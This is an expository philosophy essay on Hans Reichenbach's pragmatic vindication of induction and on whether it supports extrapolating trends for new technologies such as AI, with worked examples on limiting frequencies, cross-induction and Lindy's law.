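# Reichenbach's pragmatic vindication of induction and the forecasting of novel technologies

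## The problem of induction and what it means to vindicate a method

Induction is inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. A person makes an induction when they expect the next loaf of bread to nourish them because earlier loaves did, and a physicist makes one when they infer a law for all of space and time from a finite number of experiments. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), the Scottish philosopher David Hume concluded that no reasoning leads from the cases people have seen to the cases they haven't. Philosophers call this the problem of induction.

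In *The Pragmatic Justification of Induction*, part of a book published in 1938, the German philosopher Hans Reichenbach (1891–1953) accepted Hume's argument but still defended induction. He argued that nobody can show that induction will succeed, but we can show that it will succeed if any method does, and that this is reason enough to rely on it. Philosophers call this kind of defence a vindication. It shows that a method is the best means to an aim without showing that the method will achieve that aim.

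Reichenbach's defence makes little practical difference to whether we expect bread to nourish us or the sun to rise, because people would rely on past experience in those cases anyway. It matters more where people seriously doubt that the past is any guide, as with artificial intelligence. Governments and investors now act on forecasts that extend a measured curve of AI progress into the future, and an obvious objection is that nothing like this technology has existed before.

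### Hume's dilemma

Wesley Salmon, in *The Problem of Induction*, used an urn of balls to illustrate the gap Hume found between evidence and conclusion. Someone draws balls from the urn, finds that every black one so far tastes of licorice, and concludes that all the black balls in the urn do. The conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because somebody may have dropped in a tasteless black marble. It would follow logically if we added the premise that balls of the same colour in this urn all have the same flavour, but that premise is itself a claim about balls that nobody has tasted.

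That premise is a small instance of uniformity, the assumption that unobserved cases resemble observed ones in the relevant respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* lays out Hume's argument about uniformity premise by premise. The argument is roughly as follows.

1. Every induction needs uniformity. Without it, what happened in the observed cases has no bearing on the others.
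2. Logic cannot prove uniformity. A logical proof establishes only what nobody can deny without contradiction, and there is no contradiction in supposing that the course of nature changes and the next loaf is poisonous.
3. Experience cannot prove it either. Nature has been uniform up to now, certainly. But to get from there to the claim that it will go on being uniform, one has to assume that the unobserved will resemble the observed, which is the very thing in dispute.
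4. Logic and experience are the only sources of argument there are. So no argument supports uniformity, and no chain of reasoning leads from the premises of an induction to its conclusion.

Most people who resist this argument object to the third step. Science has an excellent record, and it seems perverse to give it no credit for that. Salmon replied with the example of a crystal gazer who, when asked whether crystal gazing is reliable, looks into the ball and announces that it will work well from now on and that science will start to do badly. If scientists may use their own method to justify it, it is hard to see why the gazer may not do the same.

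Salmon also gave a more troubling example, a "counterinductive" rule, whose user expects an outcome more often the less often it has occurred. If the outcome has turned up in one case out of ten, the user expects it in nine out of ten future cases. If the rule itself has succeeded only once in ten tries, its user can infer by the same rule that it will succeed nine times in ten from then on. The argument is absurd, but according to Salmon it supports the rule in exactly the way that the record of science supports induction.

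Hume thought people make inductions out of custom or habit, a natural instinct that no reasoning produces or prevents, and he did not advise anyone to stop. Scholars still argue about how sceptical he meant to be. Don Garrett and David Owen, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, take him to have advanced a psychological thesis about what happens in the mind when people infer, without judging whether they are entitled to. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, almost nobody before the twentieth century thought that Hume had a problem with induction; in 1926 the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad called it a skeleton in the cupboard of inductive logic. Reichenbach set out to answer the sceptical reading, which requires the further step that if no chain of reasoning supports an inference, then nobody is justified in drawing it. A vindication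 rejects this further step without disputing the four numbered ones.

Reichenbach was impatient with philosophers who called induction a habit and went no further. He remarked that even the sceptic turns the steering wheel to the right when he wants the car to go right. He agreed that induction is a habit, but wanted to settle "whether it is a good habit", meaning a useful one for actions directed at the future.

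### Validation and vindication

There may be no general problem of induction to settle. The Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson argued in 1952 that we can sensibly ask whether a particular induction is justified, and answer by the ordinary standards of how many cases were observed, how varied they were, and whether there were exceptions. But he thought that asking whether induction as a whole is justified is like asking whether the law of the land is legal, when there is no further law to check it against.

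This is partly right, but it concedes too much. Salmon (1957), in *Should We Attempt to Justify Induction?*, objected that it makes the basic rules of inference a matter of convention. Someone who chose different rules would count different conclusions as well supported, and nobody could say which rules were better for learning facts. Strawson also allowed that whether induction will keep succeeding is a separate, factual question, but that is the question most people who worry about induction wanted answered.

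Herbert Feigl, a co-founder of the Vienna Circle, drew the distinction between validation and vindication that answers Strawson. As Salmon explains it, we validate an inference by showing that an accepted rule governs it, and we validate a rule by deriving it from other accepted rules. We vindicate a decision, policy or act by showing that it is well adapted to a certain end. A bookkeeper validates an entry in the accounts by pointing to the rules of double-entry bookkeeping. If someone asks why anyone should keep books that way, she has no more rules to point to. She has to vindicate the system by saying what it is for, perhaps catching errors, and showing that it does this.

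So Strawson was correct that nobody can validate induction in general. But people might still be able to justify it, because adopting a rule is an action, and people can have good or bad reasons for an action.

Feigl (1934), in *The Logical Character of the Principle of Induction*, argued that the principle is "not a proposition at all" and is better understood as a maxim of procedure, which is to look for order in what has been observed and generalise it as simply as possible. He saw two problems with treating it as a very general belief, such as "nature is uniform". If the belief is a meaningful claim about the world, it goes beyond what anyone has observed and needs an induction to support it. If nobody could ever test it, it has no content. The rules of deduction are also maxims of procedure, but Feigl admitted that they guarantee their results, while the inductive maxim does not.

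The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Herbert Feigl* traces the idea to Feigl's 1927 doctoral dissertation, in which he criticised Reichenbach for trying to base induction on probability. In a note to the 1934 paper, Feigl welcomed Reichenbach as a recent convert.

Feigl also closed that paper with a remark that bears directly on novelty. He wrote that people placed in a "totally different universe" would still try to generalise from the known to the unknown. He thought only long and complete failure would make them give up, and that giving up would be one more induction. That last point is probably true, but the remark describes what people would do and doesn't help anyone who has to make a decision soon after arriving in that universe.

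A vindication is relative to an aim, so someone who doesn't share the aim has no reason to care about it. Clendinnen, in *Katz on the Vindication of Induction*, notes that those who have sought a vindication accept that they cannot show that induction must lead to true predictions, or even that it probably will. A method can be the best available without being good, though people tend to suppose otherwise. J. J. Katz, whom Clendinnen criticizes, held that a vindication is as impossible as a validation.

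### The physician

Reichenbach thought that Hume demanded too much of a justification for induction. A proof that an inductive conclusion is true would be sufficient to justify drawing it, but Hume treated such a proof as necessary. To show that less can be enough, Reichenbach imagined a man with a grave disease whose physician does not know whether an operation will save him but does know that "if there is any remedy, it is an operation". The man should have the operation. It would be better to know that it will work, but he has good reason to go ahead without knowing.

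The physician in this story ranks the operation above every other treatment but does not give the odds that it will work. The statement is true whether the operation saves nine patients in ten or one in ten thousand. This ranking may be enough for a man who will otherwise die next week, but a man who could live with the disease for another twenty years would want to know the odds first.

Reichenbach pointed out a different weakness. The physician's knowledge is inductive, because it comes from earlier patients, both those who had the operation and those who received other treatment, and from the assumption that this patient resembles them. Hume's third step would therefore apply to anyone who offered the story as a justification of induction. Reichenbach meant it only to illustrate the logical structure of his reasoning. For induction itself, he said, one has to establish the "if anything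 can, this can" claim without using induction. He believed he could do so, roughly because one could use induction to learn from the record of any rival method that kept succeeding.

This admission should make forecasters careful. Suppose someone says that if any method can predict where a technology is heading, extrapolating the trend line can. This resembles Reichenbach's argument, but the speaker is in the physician's position. Trend extrapolation is one specific method among several, and the claim that no other method would do better depends on how it and its competitors have performed in other cases. The claim may be sound, but it needs evidence that a proof about induction in general does not supply.

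### Trend forecasts and what they assume

A trend forecast continues a measured pattern of change without a model of its causes. Suppose an experimental electric aircraft flies 10 kilometres on one charge in its first year, and then 20, 40, 80 and 160 in the next four. A forecaster who knows nothing about batteries or wings can notice that the range has doubled every year and predict 320 kilometres for year six.

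She assumes that the ratio of each year's range to the previous year's is uniform, although the range itself has changed every year. All four ratios on record equal 2, so she infers that the fifth will too. This inference has the same form as the licorice one, with ratios in place of balls.

Her forecast depends heavily on her choice of the ratio. A colleague who looks at yearly gains expects the latest one, 80 kilometres, to repeat and predicts 240, though the gains so far have not been constant. Another colleague fits a polynomial of degree four, which passes exactly through all five measurements, and predicts 310, close to her 320. By year ten, however, the doubling gives 5,120 kilometres, the polynomial 2,560 and the constant gain 560. All three forecasters assume that something carries over from the observed years to the unobserved ones, but they disagree about what, and the five measurements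 cannot settle the disagreement.

Series like this curve do occur, although the curve may look like a trick. One comes from marking points on the rim of a circle, joining every pair with a straight line so that no three lines cross at one spot, and counting the pieces into which the lines cut the circle. One, two, three, four and five points give 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces, but six points give 31.

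Hume's dilemma applies directly to the aircraft. We can suppose without contradiction that the ratio drops to 1.1 in year six. The forecaster could reply that in other technologies, a quantity that has doubled for five years has usually kept growing quickly for a while. That reply would be reasonable if the records supported it, but it would be another induction, from other series to this one.

The forecaster is in some ways in a worse position than Hume's bread-eater, because she has only four ratios as evidence and the eater has thousands of meals. The eater also expects the next loaf to be like earlier ones, whereas she expects the aircraft to fly farther than it ever has, and causes that made no difference at 160 kilometres may matter at that distance. An engineer might know that past a certain range extra batteries add more weight than they are worth, but a pure trend forecast excludes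 such knowledge by definition.

To call a domain radically new is to deny uniformity for it, that is, to claim that neither the history of other technologies nor the domain's own early years resemble its future in the respect that matters. Reichenbach never assumed uniformity, so this denial does not directly contradict him, but it leaves open whether his vindication holds in such a domain, or holds only in a form too weak to use. Even if the vindication holds, it may not justify acting on a forecast. A government that drafts a law or a company that finances a data centre on the basis of an AI trend line has, at best, an assurance that no other method would serve it better, but no estimate of how likely the forecast is to be right.

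## Reichenbach's argument that induction is the best available wager

Reichenbach set out to show, without using induction, that induction succeeds if any method does. This required a precise definition of success. "Foreseeing the future" was too vague, so he replaced it with a mathematical aim, finding the proportion that an outcome settles on as a series of events continues forever. Given this aim, the central step of the argument takes only a few lines.

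### The limiting relative frequency and the straight rule

Take a series of events, each of which either has some feature or lacks it. The philosopher Briesen, in *In Defence of Science*, uses the invented example of people who eat a death cap mushroom, most of whom die. Write 1 for each death and 0 for each survival. If m of the first n people died, the relative frequency of death so far is

fₙ = m/n.

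In Briesen's example 800 of the first 1,000 people died, so f₁₀₀₀ = 0.8.

This frequency changes as more cases come in. The limiting relative frequency is the value it settles on, if there is one. More precisely, fₙ has the limit p if, for every number ε greater than zero, there is a stage N such that fₙ stays between p − ε and p + ε from N onwards.

The number ε is a tolerance. If the limit is 0.8, then for any positive tolerance, however small, there must be a point in the series after which the frequency always stays within that tolerance of 0.8. For a tolerance of 0.0001, that point will probably come much later than for 0.01. The frequency can pass through 0.8, or stay close to it for a long time, without having 0.8 as its limit.

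The straight rule, which Reichenbach called the principle of induction, is to take the frequency observed so far as the limiting frequency. If 800 of the first 1,000 mushroom eaters die, the rule's user puts the limiting frequency of death at 0.8. If 700 of the next 1,000 die, she revises her estimate to 0.75. The inductions that worried Hume are a special case. Every loaf so far has nourished, so the observed frequency is 1, and the rule's user takes 1 as the limit.

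### Why the rule finds the limit

Suppose a series has a limit p, and choose any tolerance. By the definition of a limit, there is a stage N from which fₙ always stays within that tolerance of p. The value the straight rule gives at stage n is fₙ, so every value it gives from stage N onwards is also within that tolerance of p.

Reichenbach noted in *Philosophical Foundations of Probability* that the result follows from the definition of the limit. The proof's only premise about nature is the supposition that the limit exists, so it isn't circular in the way Hume objects to in the third step of his argument.

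For an example, take the series that repeats 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 for ever. The rule's user starts badly, with the value 1 for the first four cases. At the fifth she reaches 0.8, by the ninth she is back up at 8/9, and at the tenth she is at 0.8 again. The swings shrink, because after n cases the frequency is never more than 0.8/n away from 0.8. She is therefore within 0.01 of the limit from the 80th case onwards, and within 0.001 from the 800th. (Such a series is perfectly regular, but Reichenbach did not require the events to be random.)

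The proof separates the straight rule from other rules, though it may look too easy to be worth anything. Reichenbach imagined a man who always adds a fixed amount to the observed frequency. If the amount is 0.1, his estimates in this series settle at 0.9 and stay wrong. Salmon's counterinductive rule also fails here, settling at 0.2, and it gives the correct limit only when that limit is exactly one half.

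The proof shows that N exists but not what it is, and this gap matters for forecasters. We could calculate N for the repeating series because a formula generates it. Reichenbach contrasted such series with those that people can only observe one element after another, which include the mushroom eaters and nearly everything else that anyone wants to predict. There is no formula for these, and the first 1,000 cases do not constrain the limit. If deaths and survivals strictly alternated from the 1,001st case on, the limit would be 0.5, although the frequency would still be 0.53 after 10,000 cases.

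Reichenbach knew this and replied that in applications we should read "limit" as "practical limit", which a series has if its frequency settles within a number of cases that people could actually observe. This removes the reference to infinity but requires the stronger supposition that the series settles soon enough to be useful.

### A series that never settles

A series with no limit is easy to construct. One example is a single one followed by two zeros, four ones, eight zeros, and so on, with each block twice as long as the last.

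| Elements so far | Latest block | Ones so far | Frequency of ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 one | 1 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 2 zeros | 1 | 0.333 |
| 7 | 4 ones | 5 | 0.714 |
| 15 | 8 zeros | 5 | 0.333 |
| 31 | 16 ones | 21 | 0.677 |
| 63 | 32 zeros | 21 | 0.333 |
| 127 | 64 ones | 85 | 0.669 |
| 255 | 128 zeros | 85 | 0.333 |

The frequency is exactly 1/3 at the end of every block of zeros and slightly above 2/3 at the end of every block of ones, getting closer to 2/3 each time. It therefore has no limit. If it had one, it would eventually stay within 0.1 of that limit, in a band 0.2 wide, but it keeps swinging across a range of at least 1/3.

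The straight rule works badly here. After 63 elements, its user estimates the limit at 1/3, but the next 64 elements are all ones. She raises her estimate to 0.669, and the next 128 elements are all zeros. Her corrections never help, and each run that goes against her estimate is longer than the one before.

Reichenbach's defence is that no other method would have found a limit either, because the series has none. This is true, but a child who notices that the blocks double in length can predict every element of the series. Failing to find a limit is therefore different from failing to predict, and much of the argument's force depends on how Reichenbach dealt with that difference.

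### Why Reichenbach chose this aim

Reichenbach stated that the aim of induction is to find series of events whose frequency converges toward a limit. He chose this aim because he thought prediction requires probabilities, which he defined as limits of relative frequencies.

Reichenbach did not assume that such limits exist. In *The Theory of Probability* (1949), he treated the statement that there is a probability in a given case as synthetic, meaning a claim about the world that logic and mathematics cannot establish. The probability calculus derives new probabilities from given ones, so the first ones have to come from somewhere else. In the 1938 argument, he called a world "predictable" if it has enough order for people to construct series with limits, and admitted that we do not know whether ours does.

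Few philosophers now accept the definition. In *Relative Frequencies*, van Fraassen says that it "cannot be true", although he wants to keep Reichenbach's idea that the statistical theories of physics are about actual frequencies and nothing else. It seems to me that the vindication needs only something weaker than the definition.

Someone who thinks probability is a degree of belief may still want to know what proportion of mushroom eaters will die, and the convergence proof holds for that proportion whether or not we call it a probability.

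A more pressing objection is that the aim of finding limits of frequencies is too narrow, because people could foresee the future without finding any. Reichenbach answered that he had widened the usual aim of finding causal laws. Knowing for certain that one kind of event always follows another means knowing a frequency whose limit is 1, so causal laws are a special case of statistical ones.

That covers exceptionless laws but not the doubling blocks, where a child predicts perfectly even though the frequency of ones has no limit. Reichenbach replied that he required only that some series have a limit, and that successful prediction always produces such a series. If we write 1 whenever the child's prediction comes true and 0 whenever it fails, the new series is all ones, so the frequency of ones has a limit of 1. More generally, if a method keeps predicting well, the frequency of its successes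 settles at a high value. So wherever prediction is possible, some series has a limit, and the straight rule will find that limit if it is applied to the right series.

This is a good reply to the charge of narrowness, but it depends heavily on the last condition. Someone who counts ones and zeros in the doubling blocks will never succeed, and following the straight rule will not lead her to count something else. The aircraft forecaster also had to choose what to count. She could use the straight rule to put the limit at 1 only after making the difficult decision to ask, for each year, whether the range had doubled.

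### The premises

Briesen reconstructs the argument in four steps, which run roughly as follows.

1. Either the world behaves uniformly, and there are limiting relative frequencies, or it does not, and there are none.
2. If there are limiting frequencies, induction is guaranteed to find them in the long run.
3. If there are none, no method of prediction succeeds, whether inductive or not.
4. Therefore induction is the optimal method, because it is guaranteed to be no worse than any other and may be better.

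The first premise is true by logic if "uniform" means "having limiting frequencies", as it does for Reichenbach. Unlike the ordinary idea of uniformity, this definition doesn't require unobserved cases to resemble observed ones. Suppose that 800 of the first 1,000 people who eat death caps die, and nobody ever dies of a death cap again. The later cases look nothing like the earlier ones, but the frequency of deaths still has a limit, which is 0. Because the definition allows this, Reichenbach could argue without assuming what Hume said nobody could prove, but for the same reason we can infer little about the next case from his conclusion.

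The second premise is the convergence proof, which depends only on definitions. It covers only a person who keeps using the rule and correcting the result, not someone who uses it once.

The main problem is the third premise, in which "succeeds" can mean two things. The premise is trivially true if "succeeds" means finding a limit, but substantive if it means predicting events. Briesen thinks the substantive claim is false, since a soothsayer might foresee each event in a series that has no limit. The doubling blocks illustrate the same point without supernatural foresight. Reichenbach replies that the soothsayer's successes would form a series with a limit. This reply applies induction to the methods of predicting events rather than to the events, and further argument is needed to show that it helps anyone who wants to predict the events themselves.

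The conclusion follows if "success" keeps the first meaning throughout. It is then the claim that a person who persists with the straight rule will eventually come within any distance she chooses of the limit and stay there, provided a limit exists, and that nobody will find one otherwise.

Reichenbach compared the user of induction with a physician who says that only an operation could save a patient, and with Magellan, who had to sail along the coast of the Americas to find a way through, whether or not there was one. But induction is not the only way to reach the limit of a frequency. Reichenbach conceded that any rule that adds to the observed frequency a correction which shrinks to zero will also reach the limit, if there is one. His proof about the straight rule, which projects the observed frequency unchanged, is therefore closer to saying that if anything will save the patient, an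 operation will too. This gives us a reason to use induction, but not to reject the other rules.

Briesen raises another difficulty about "no worse than any other". The argument compares methods of prediction but leaves out the option of making no prediction. If people want to avoid false beliefs as well as hold true ones, then in a world without limits they would do better to suspend judgment than to follow the straight rule. The only reply Briesen sees is that people have to make predictions to survive. That is plausible for food and traffic, but less so for a company that is free to leave its money in the bank.

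Reichenbach believed he had solved Hume's problem, but most philosophers have not agreed. Salmon (1991), in *Hans Reichenbach's vindication of induction*, reports that most of those who addressed the problem thought it a pseudo-problem, much as Strawson did. Dismissing the problem in this way does not challenge Reichenbach's convergence proof.

### Blind and appraised posits

If the proof concerns only the whole procedure, it is unclear how it helps someone who has observed one frequency and must make a decision today. Reichenbach answered that she should posit that the limit is 0.8 rather than assert it. To posit a statement is to treat it as true for the purpose of action, as a gambler does with the outcome he bets on.

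Reichenbach distinguished two kinds of posit. A gambler who bets that a fair die will not show a six knows that this outcome has a frequency of 5/6. Reichenbach called that number the weight of the posit, and he called a posit whose weight is known an appraised posit. For him, 5/6 is the frequency over a long series of throws, and a single throw has no probability of its own. He called the probability of a single throw "fictitious" but allowed people to speak of it, because those who act on it repeatedly will be right most often.

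Reichenbach called the posit that the limit is 0.8 a blind posit because its weight is unknown. It may be a bad posit even though it is the best one available.

The straight rule by itself gives no margin of error, even after 1,000 cases. If those 1,000 people had been drawn at random from a large population, a statistician could calculate a margin of about two and a half percentage points either way, at the conventional 95% level. But that calculation assumes that every draw has the same fixed probability and that the draws do not influence one another. Anyone entitled to assume this about future mushroom eaters has already made a large induction.

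Reichenbach used urns to show how a blind posit can become an appraised one. Three urns contain white balls in the proportions 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. Someone picks an urn at random, draws a ball four times, putting it back each time, and gets three whites. By the straight rule, we posit that the proportion in this urn is 3/4. The chance of exactly three whites in four draws is 27/64 from the urn with 3/4 white, 16/64 from the urn with 1/2, and 3/64 from the urn with 1/4. The weight of the posit is therefore 27/(27 + 16 + 3), or about 0.59.

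Now suppose there are twenty urns, of which nineteen have 1/4 white and one has 3/4. The same four draws give the posit of 3/4 a weight of only 27/84, or about 0.32. The gambler should abandon the straight rule's answer and posit 1/4, because he is more likely to have had a lucky run from a common urn than to have picked the rare one. Reichenbach used the term cross-induction for correcting an induction in one series by what has been found in others, and he thought that most of the success of science came from linking inductions in this way.

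The gambler could work out these weights only because he knew what the urns contained. In practice, we have to learn that by further inductions, whose results are blind posits until we use other inductions to appraise them. Each appraisal introduces new blind posits, so some always remain. Reichenbach concluded that "the system of knowledge, as a whole, is a blind posit", and he meant this to apply to the prediction that the sun will rise tomorrow as much as to quantum theory.

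Reichenbach also held that a connected system of inductions is better justified than a single one, since it will lead to success sooner. The urn example shows the appeal of this claim, but the advantage depends on the gambler being right about the other nineteen urns. If he is wrong about them, his correction replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

The vindication cannot show that a forecast is probable. A forecaster who gives a technology a 70% chance of reaching some level by 2030 needs to get that number from other records or from a model. If she has neither, her forecast is a blind posit, and 70% is a guess at its weight.

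### From frequencies to curves

Most technology forecasts extend a curve, and Reichenbach made a separate argument for fitting curves. A physicist who has measured a quantity at several points can begin by joining the points with straight lines. If a continuous law connects the quantities, the physicist can bring the chain of lines as close to it as desired by continuing to add measurements between the old ones. This argument has the same form as the one about frequencies, since it shows that the procedure will find the law if there is one. Reichenbach said that physicists prefer a smooth curve to a jagged chain because the curve also approximates the quantity's rate of change reasonably well.

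But this justifies only filling in the curve between measurements. Reichenbach denied that the measurements alone justify extending it far beyond them, because two smooth curves can nearly coincide over the observed range and separate widely outside it, as the doubling forecast and the polynomial did for the aircraft. He thought a physicist in that position with nothing else to go on should admit ignorance.

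Reichenbach made an exception for cases where facts of another kind fix the shape of the curve. Sometimes a physicist already knows the form of the equation and takes measurements only to determine its constants. Reichenbach thought Einstein's prediction that the sun's gravity bends starlight would have been unwarranted if Einstein had based it only on the irregular orbit of Mercury. Einstein could make the prediction because he saw that gravitation and acceleration are equivalent, which let him draw on a much wider body of observations.

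The aircraft forecaster has no such facts. She can still apply the straight rule to her yearly ratios, posit that doubling will continue, and revise the posit each year when the new figure arrives. Reichenbach's proof covers that practice, assuming the frequency of doublings has a limit, but not a single forecast for year ten that somebody has to act on before any corrections come in.

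## The case that the argument still holds in a radically new domain

A person who says that AI is radically new, and that its past progress is therefore no guide to its future, denies uniformity for one domain. Reichenbach can grant this because his vindication never assumed uniformity. The convergence proof holds for a new technology as much as for a familiar one.

Reichenbach thought we should give up predicting only if we knew that we would fail. He compared us to a man who wants to fish in an unexplored part of the sea. Nobody can tell the man whether there are fish there, but he should cast his net, because otherwise he is certain to catch nothing.

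Novelty also gives induction's rivals no advantage, because it is as much a reason to doubt them as to doubt induction. Suppose an investor distrusts the AI trend line because the domain is new, and relies instead on a panel of experts who expect progress to stall. If the experts keep being right, anyone who uses induction can learn from their record to follow them. If they don't, the investor had no good reason to prefer them.

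Reichenbach's argument is a strong defence of induction in general, but not of trend extrapolation in particular. How much it helps a forecaster depends on what "radically new" means.

### Four meanings of "radically new"

People who call a domain radically new may mean only that it is young and there are few data so far. The proof doesn't depend on the number of cases, so it applies from the first one, but the early answers can be poor. The forecaster of the electric aircraft has seen only four doublings. Even if the years were independent, an aircraft whose range doubled in only 84% of years would produce four doublings in a row about half the time. The vindication gives her an answer and a way to correct it, but no reason yet to trust the answer.

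By a radically new domain, other people mean one where a trend break is ahead. The vindication still holds, because a limit is compatible with any number of early surprises. Suppose the aircraft's range doubles every year for four years and then never again. The limiting frequency of doublings is 0, and someone using the straight rule will approach it, though slowly. After four years without a doubling she still estimates the limit at 0.5, and her estimate falls to 0.1 only after 36 years without one.

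She could speed this up by restarting her count after the break. Reichenbach's proof would still apply, because dropping a finite number of cases from the start of a series doesn't change its limit. The proof doesn't apply to someone who always counts only the last few years, which is tempting with a fast-moving technology. In the repeating series 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, the limit is 0.8, but a person who counts only the latest three cases will always estimate either 1 or 2/3. Restarting the count also can't help with decisions made before the break, such as building a factory the year before.

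A more serious claim is that the domain has no stable frequencies at all. If so, the statement that the straight rule will find a limit if any method can is only vacuously true, because there is no limit to find. Reichenbach pointed out, however, that a series without a limit may divide into parts that have limits. If a series alternates between blocks of ones and blocks of zeros, each twice as long as the last, the frequency of ones never settles, but every odd-numbered block contains only ones and every even-numbered block only zeros. He called such series reducible, and he counted a world as predictable if it consists of them.

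So a technology whose yearly growth never settles could still be predictable if, say, growth always slowed two years after investment fell. But someone has to find the right way to divide the series. Reichenbach claimed that the inductive procedure would automatically separate the series with limits from those without. That seems too optimistic, because no finite stretch of a series shows whether it has a limit, so nobody can be sure of having sorted them correctly.

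The most extreme claim is that no method can predict the domain. The vindication is then again trivially true but unhelpful. Reichenbach accepted this, remarking that if we do not succeed, "then our trial was in vain". But it's hard to see how anyone could know that a domain is unpredictable when it has only just appeared. A long record of failed forecasts would be evidence, but a new domain has no such record, and an inference from failures elsewhere is another induction. The claim also rules out predictions that many of the people who might want to make it would draw from it, such as that the AI boom will soon be over because AI is unpredictable.

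The vindication therefore holds for all four kinds of novelty, but this is a modest result, because the claim follows from definitions and no fact about a technology could refute it. It is useful when data are few. When a trend breaks, it helps only after the break, and it is useless if there is no limiting frequency to find.

### Global and local doubt

So far we have considered the new domain alone, as if nobody knew about anything else. That is the right way to answer Hume, because he doubts every inference from the observed to the unobserved, which leaves no other evidence to consult. A vindication may then be the only defence available.

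People who think AI's past is no guide to its future doubt induction only in that domain. They still trust bridges and weather records, and most of them have opinions about how earlier technologies developed. Both they and the forecasters who disagree with them have evidence from outside AI.

Reichenbach's rule of induction, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes in full, contains a condition that makes it harder for the forecaster to rely on him. We are to posit the observed frequency if "nothing is known about the probability of the second level". A second-level probability is the frequency with which series of some kind have a particular limit. In Reichenbach's urn example, it is the chance of picking an urn with a given proportion of white balls.

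A forecaster who knows how other technologies fared is in a similar position to the gambler who knew what the other urns contained. She can't defend extrapolating the AI curve by saying she has no other evidence.

Her opponent can't use Hume's argument either, since it applies as much to whether bread will nourish us as to AI. He needs a reason to doubt induction about AI in particular. Nearly any reason he gives, such as that earlier technologies grew quickly and then levelled off, will be an induction from other domains to this one. He then accepts that the past is a guide and disputes only which part of it is the better one.

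### Carbon and cross-induction

Reichenbach called the linking of inductions with one another concatenated induction. He ultimately recommended it over the straight rule alone as the best procedure we know for predicting the future. It is meant to replace the straight rule's answer where that answer would be wrong or would become correct too late.

Reichenbach's simplest example is a cross-induction about melting. He wrote in 1938 that chemists had found that almost all substances melt if heated enough, but nobody had yet liquefied carbon. He arranged the results in a grid, with a row for each substance and the temperature rising from left to right. Part of the grid, with real temperatures filled in, looks like this:

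| | 1,000 °C | 1,200 °C | 1,400 °C | 1,600 °C | 1,800 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | solid | melted | melted | melted | melted |
| Iron | solid | solid | solid | melted | melted |
| Carbon | solid | solid | solid | solid | solid |

Carbon is solid at every temperature in its row of the grid, so someone who applies the straight rule to that row alone posits that it will stay solid however hot it gets. The other rows all end in melting, and someone who takes them into account posits that carbon will melt too. Chemists took the second view and concluded that their furnaces were not hot enough.

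Counting how many rows end in melting lets us assign a weight to the posit about each row, which in Reichenbach's terms turns it from a blind posit into an appraised one. The posit that carbon never melts gets a low weight.

The chemists were right that carbon can melt, but Reichenbach didn't mention that it melts only under high pressure, roughly a hundred times that of the atmosphere. At atmospheric pressure, heated carbon turns straight from solid to vapour. Chemists could correctly infer from other substances that carbon would melt, but not that it would need high pressure, because copper and iron melt without any extra pressure.

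In this example the cross-induction counts against continuing a series, but it can also count in favour. Galileo had found a law for falling bodies and Kepler had found laws for the planets. Once Newton covered both with a single formula, observations of falling bodies supported predictions about planets, and vice versa. The same formula gave the attraction between balls of lead, which Henry Cavendish first measured about a century later. Reichenbach took such cases to show that linked inductions let us predict what will happen in novel conditions, before we have any series of observations to extend. This is probably his best answer to people who think that a new thing must be unpredictable.

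Suppose that 20 earlier vehicles, like the aircraft, doubled their range four years running. If 15 of them doubled it again the next year, the posit that the aircraft will do so has a weight of 0.75. If only five did, the weight is 0.25, and the forecaster should posit a break in the trend, even though she has never seen one in the aircraft's own series.

The figures for the vehicles are invented. In real records, some trends stop and others continue. Scott Alexander's blog post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026) describes the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engine and then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres per hour. It also describes solar power, which kept growing at the same rate while official forecasters predicted every year that its growth would level off.

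Whether to expect AI to follow the pattern of airspeed or of solar power depends on which rows belong in the grid with it, and cross-induction doesn't settle that. Chemists could group carbon with copper because both were substances they had heated in a furnace. People agree less about what AI should be grouped with, and a person who calls it radically new may mean that nothing belongs in the same grid.

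### Lasting as long again

Alexander thinks the best way to predict how long a trend will last is to understand the process behind it. For people who don't understand the process, he recommends Lindy's law as the default, which is to expect a trend to continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

He motivates the law with the example of a geyser. If a sign says that it last erupted 100,000 years ago, an eruption within the next hour would be an extraordinary coincidence. If it last erupted ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour is quite likely. A visitor who knows nothing else about geysers can get a rough idea of the timescale on which this one erupts from the time since its last eruption.

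To get numbers, we need a formula. If a trend has lasted T years, take the chance that it lasts at least t more to be

T/(T + t).

Alexander dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, which makes it seven years old. Its chance of lasting two more years is 7/9, so its chance of ending within two years is 2/9, or about 22%, the figure he gives. If it began in 2017, which he also mentions as a possible starting date, it would be nine years old and the chance would be 2/11, or about 18%.

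Alexander describes the expected seven more years as both the average and the median, but under this formula it is only the median. When t equals T, the chance of survival is one half, so the median is seven more years. The mean is infinite because very long survival is too likely for the average to be finite. The trend has a 1 in 100 chance of lasting another 693 years and a 1 in 1,000 chance of lasting another 6,993. If every trend ended by its 70th year, the mean would be about 16 more years. With a cut-off of 700 years it would be 32, and with 7,000 it would be 48.

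A version of the law with a finite mean gives different odds. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), which concerns how long detectable signs of alien technology might last, proves that if the mean remaining life is proportional to age, long lifetimes must be rarer than the formula above makes them. If the mean remaining life equals the age T, the chance of lasting t more years is the square of T/(T + t). A seven-year trend then has a 40% chance of breaking within two years, and its median remaining life is 2.9 years. The chance of a break is 22% if "about as long again" refers to the median remaining life instead of the mean.

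The Princeton astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published the formula with the infinite mean in *Nature* in 1993. According to *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000), he thought of it at the Berlin Wall in 1969. Gott later explained in *New Scientist* that if nothing is special about when you observe something, there is a 95% chance that you are seeing it in the middle 95% of its life. In that case, its future is between 1/39 and 39 times as long as its past. A seven-year trend would therefore last another nine weeks to 273 years.

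The 7/9 comes from the same reasoning. A seven-year-old trend will last at least two more years if it is now in the first 7/9 of its life. If we are equally likely to be observing it at any point in its life, the chance of that is 7/9.

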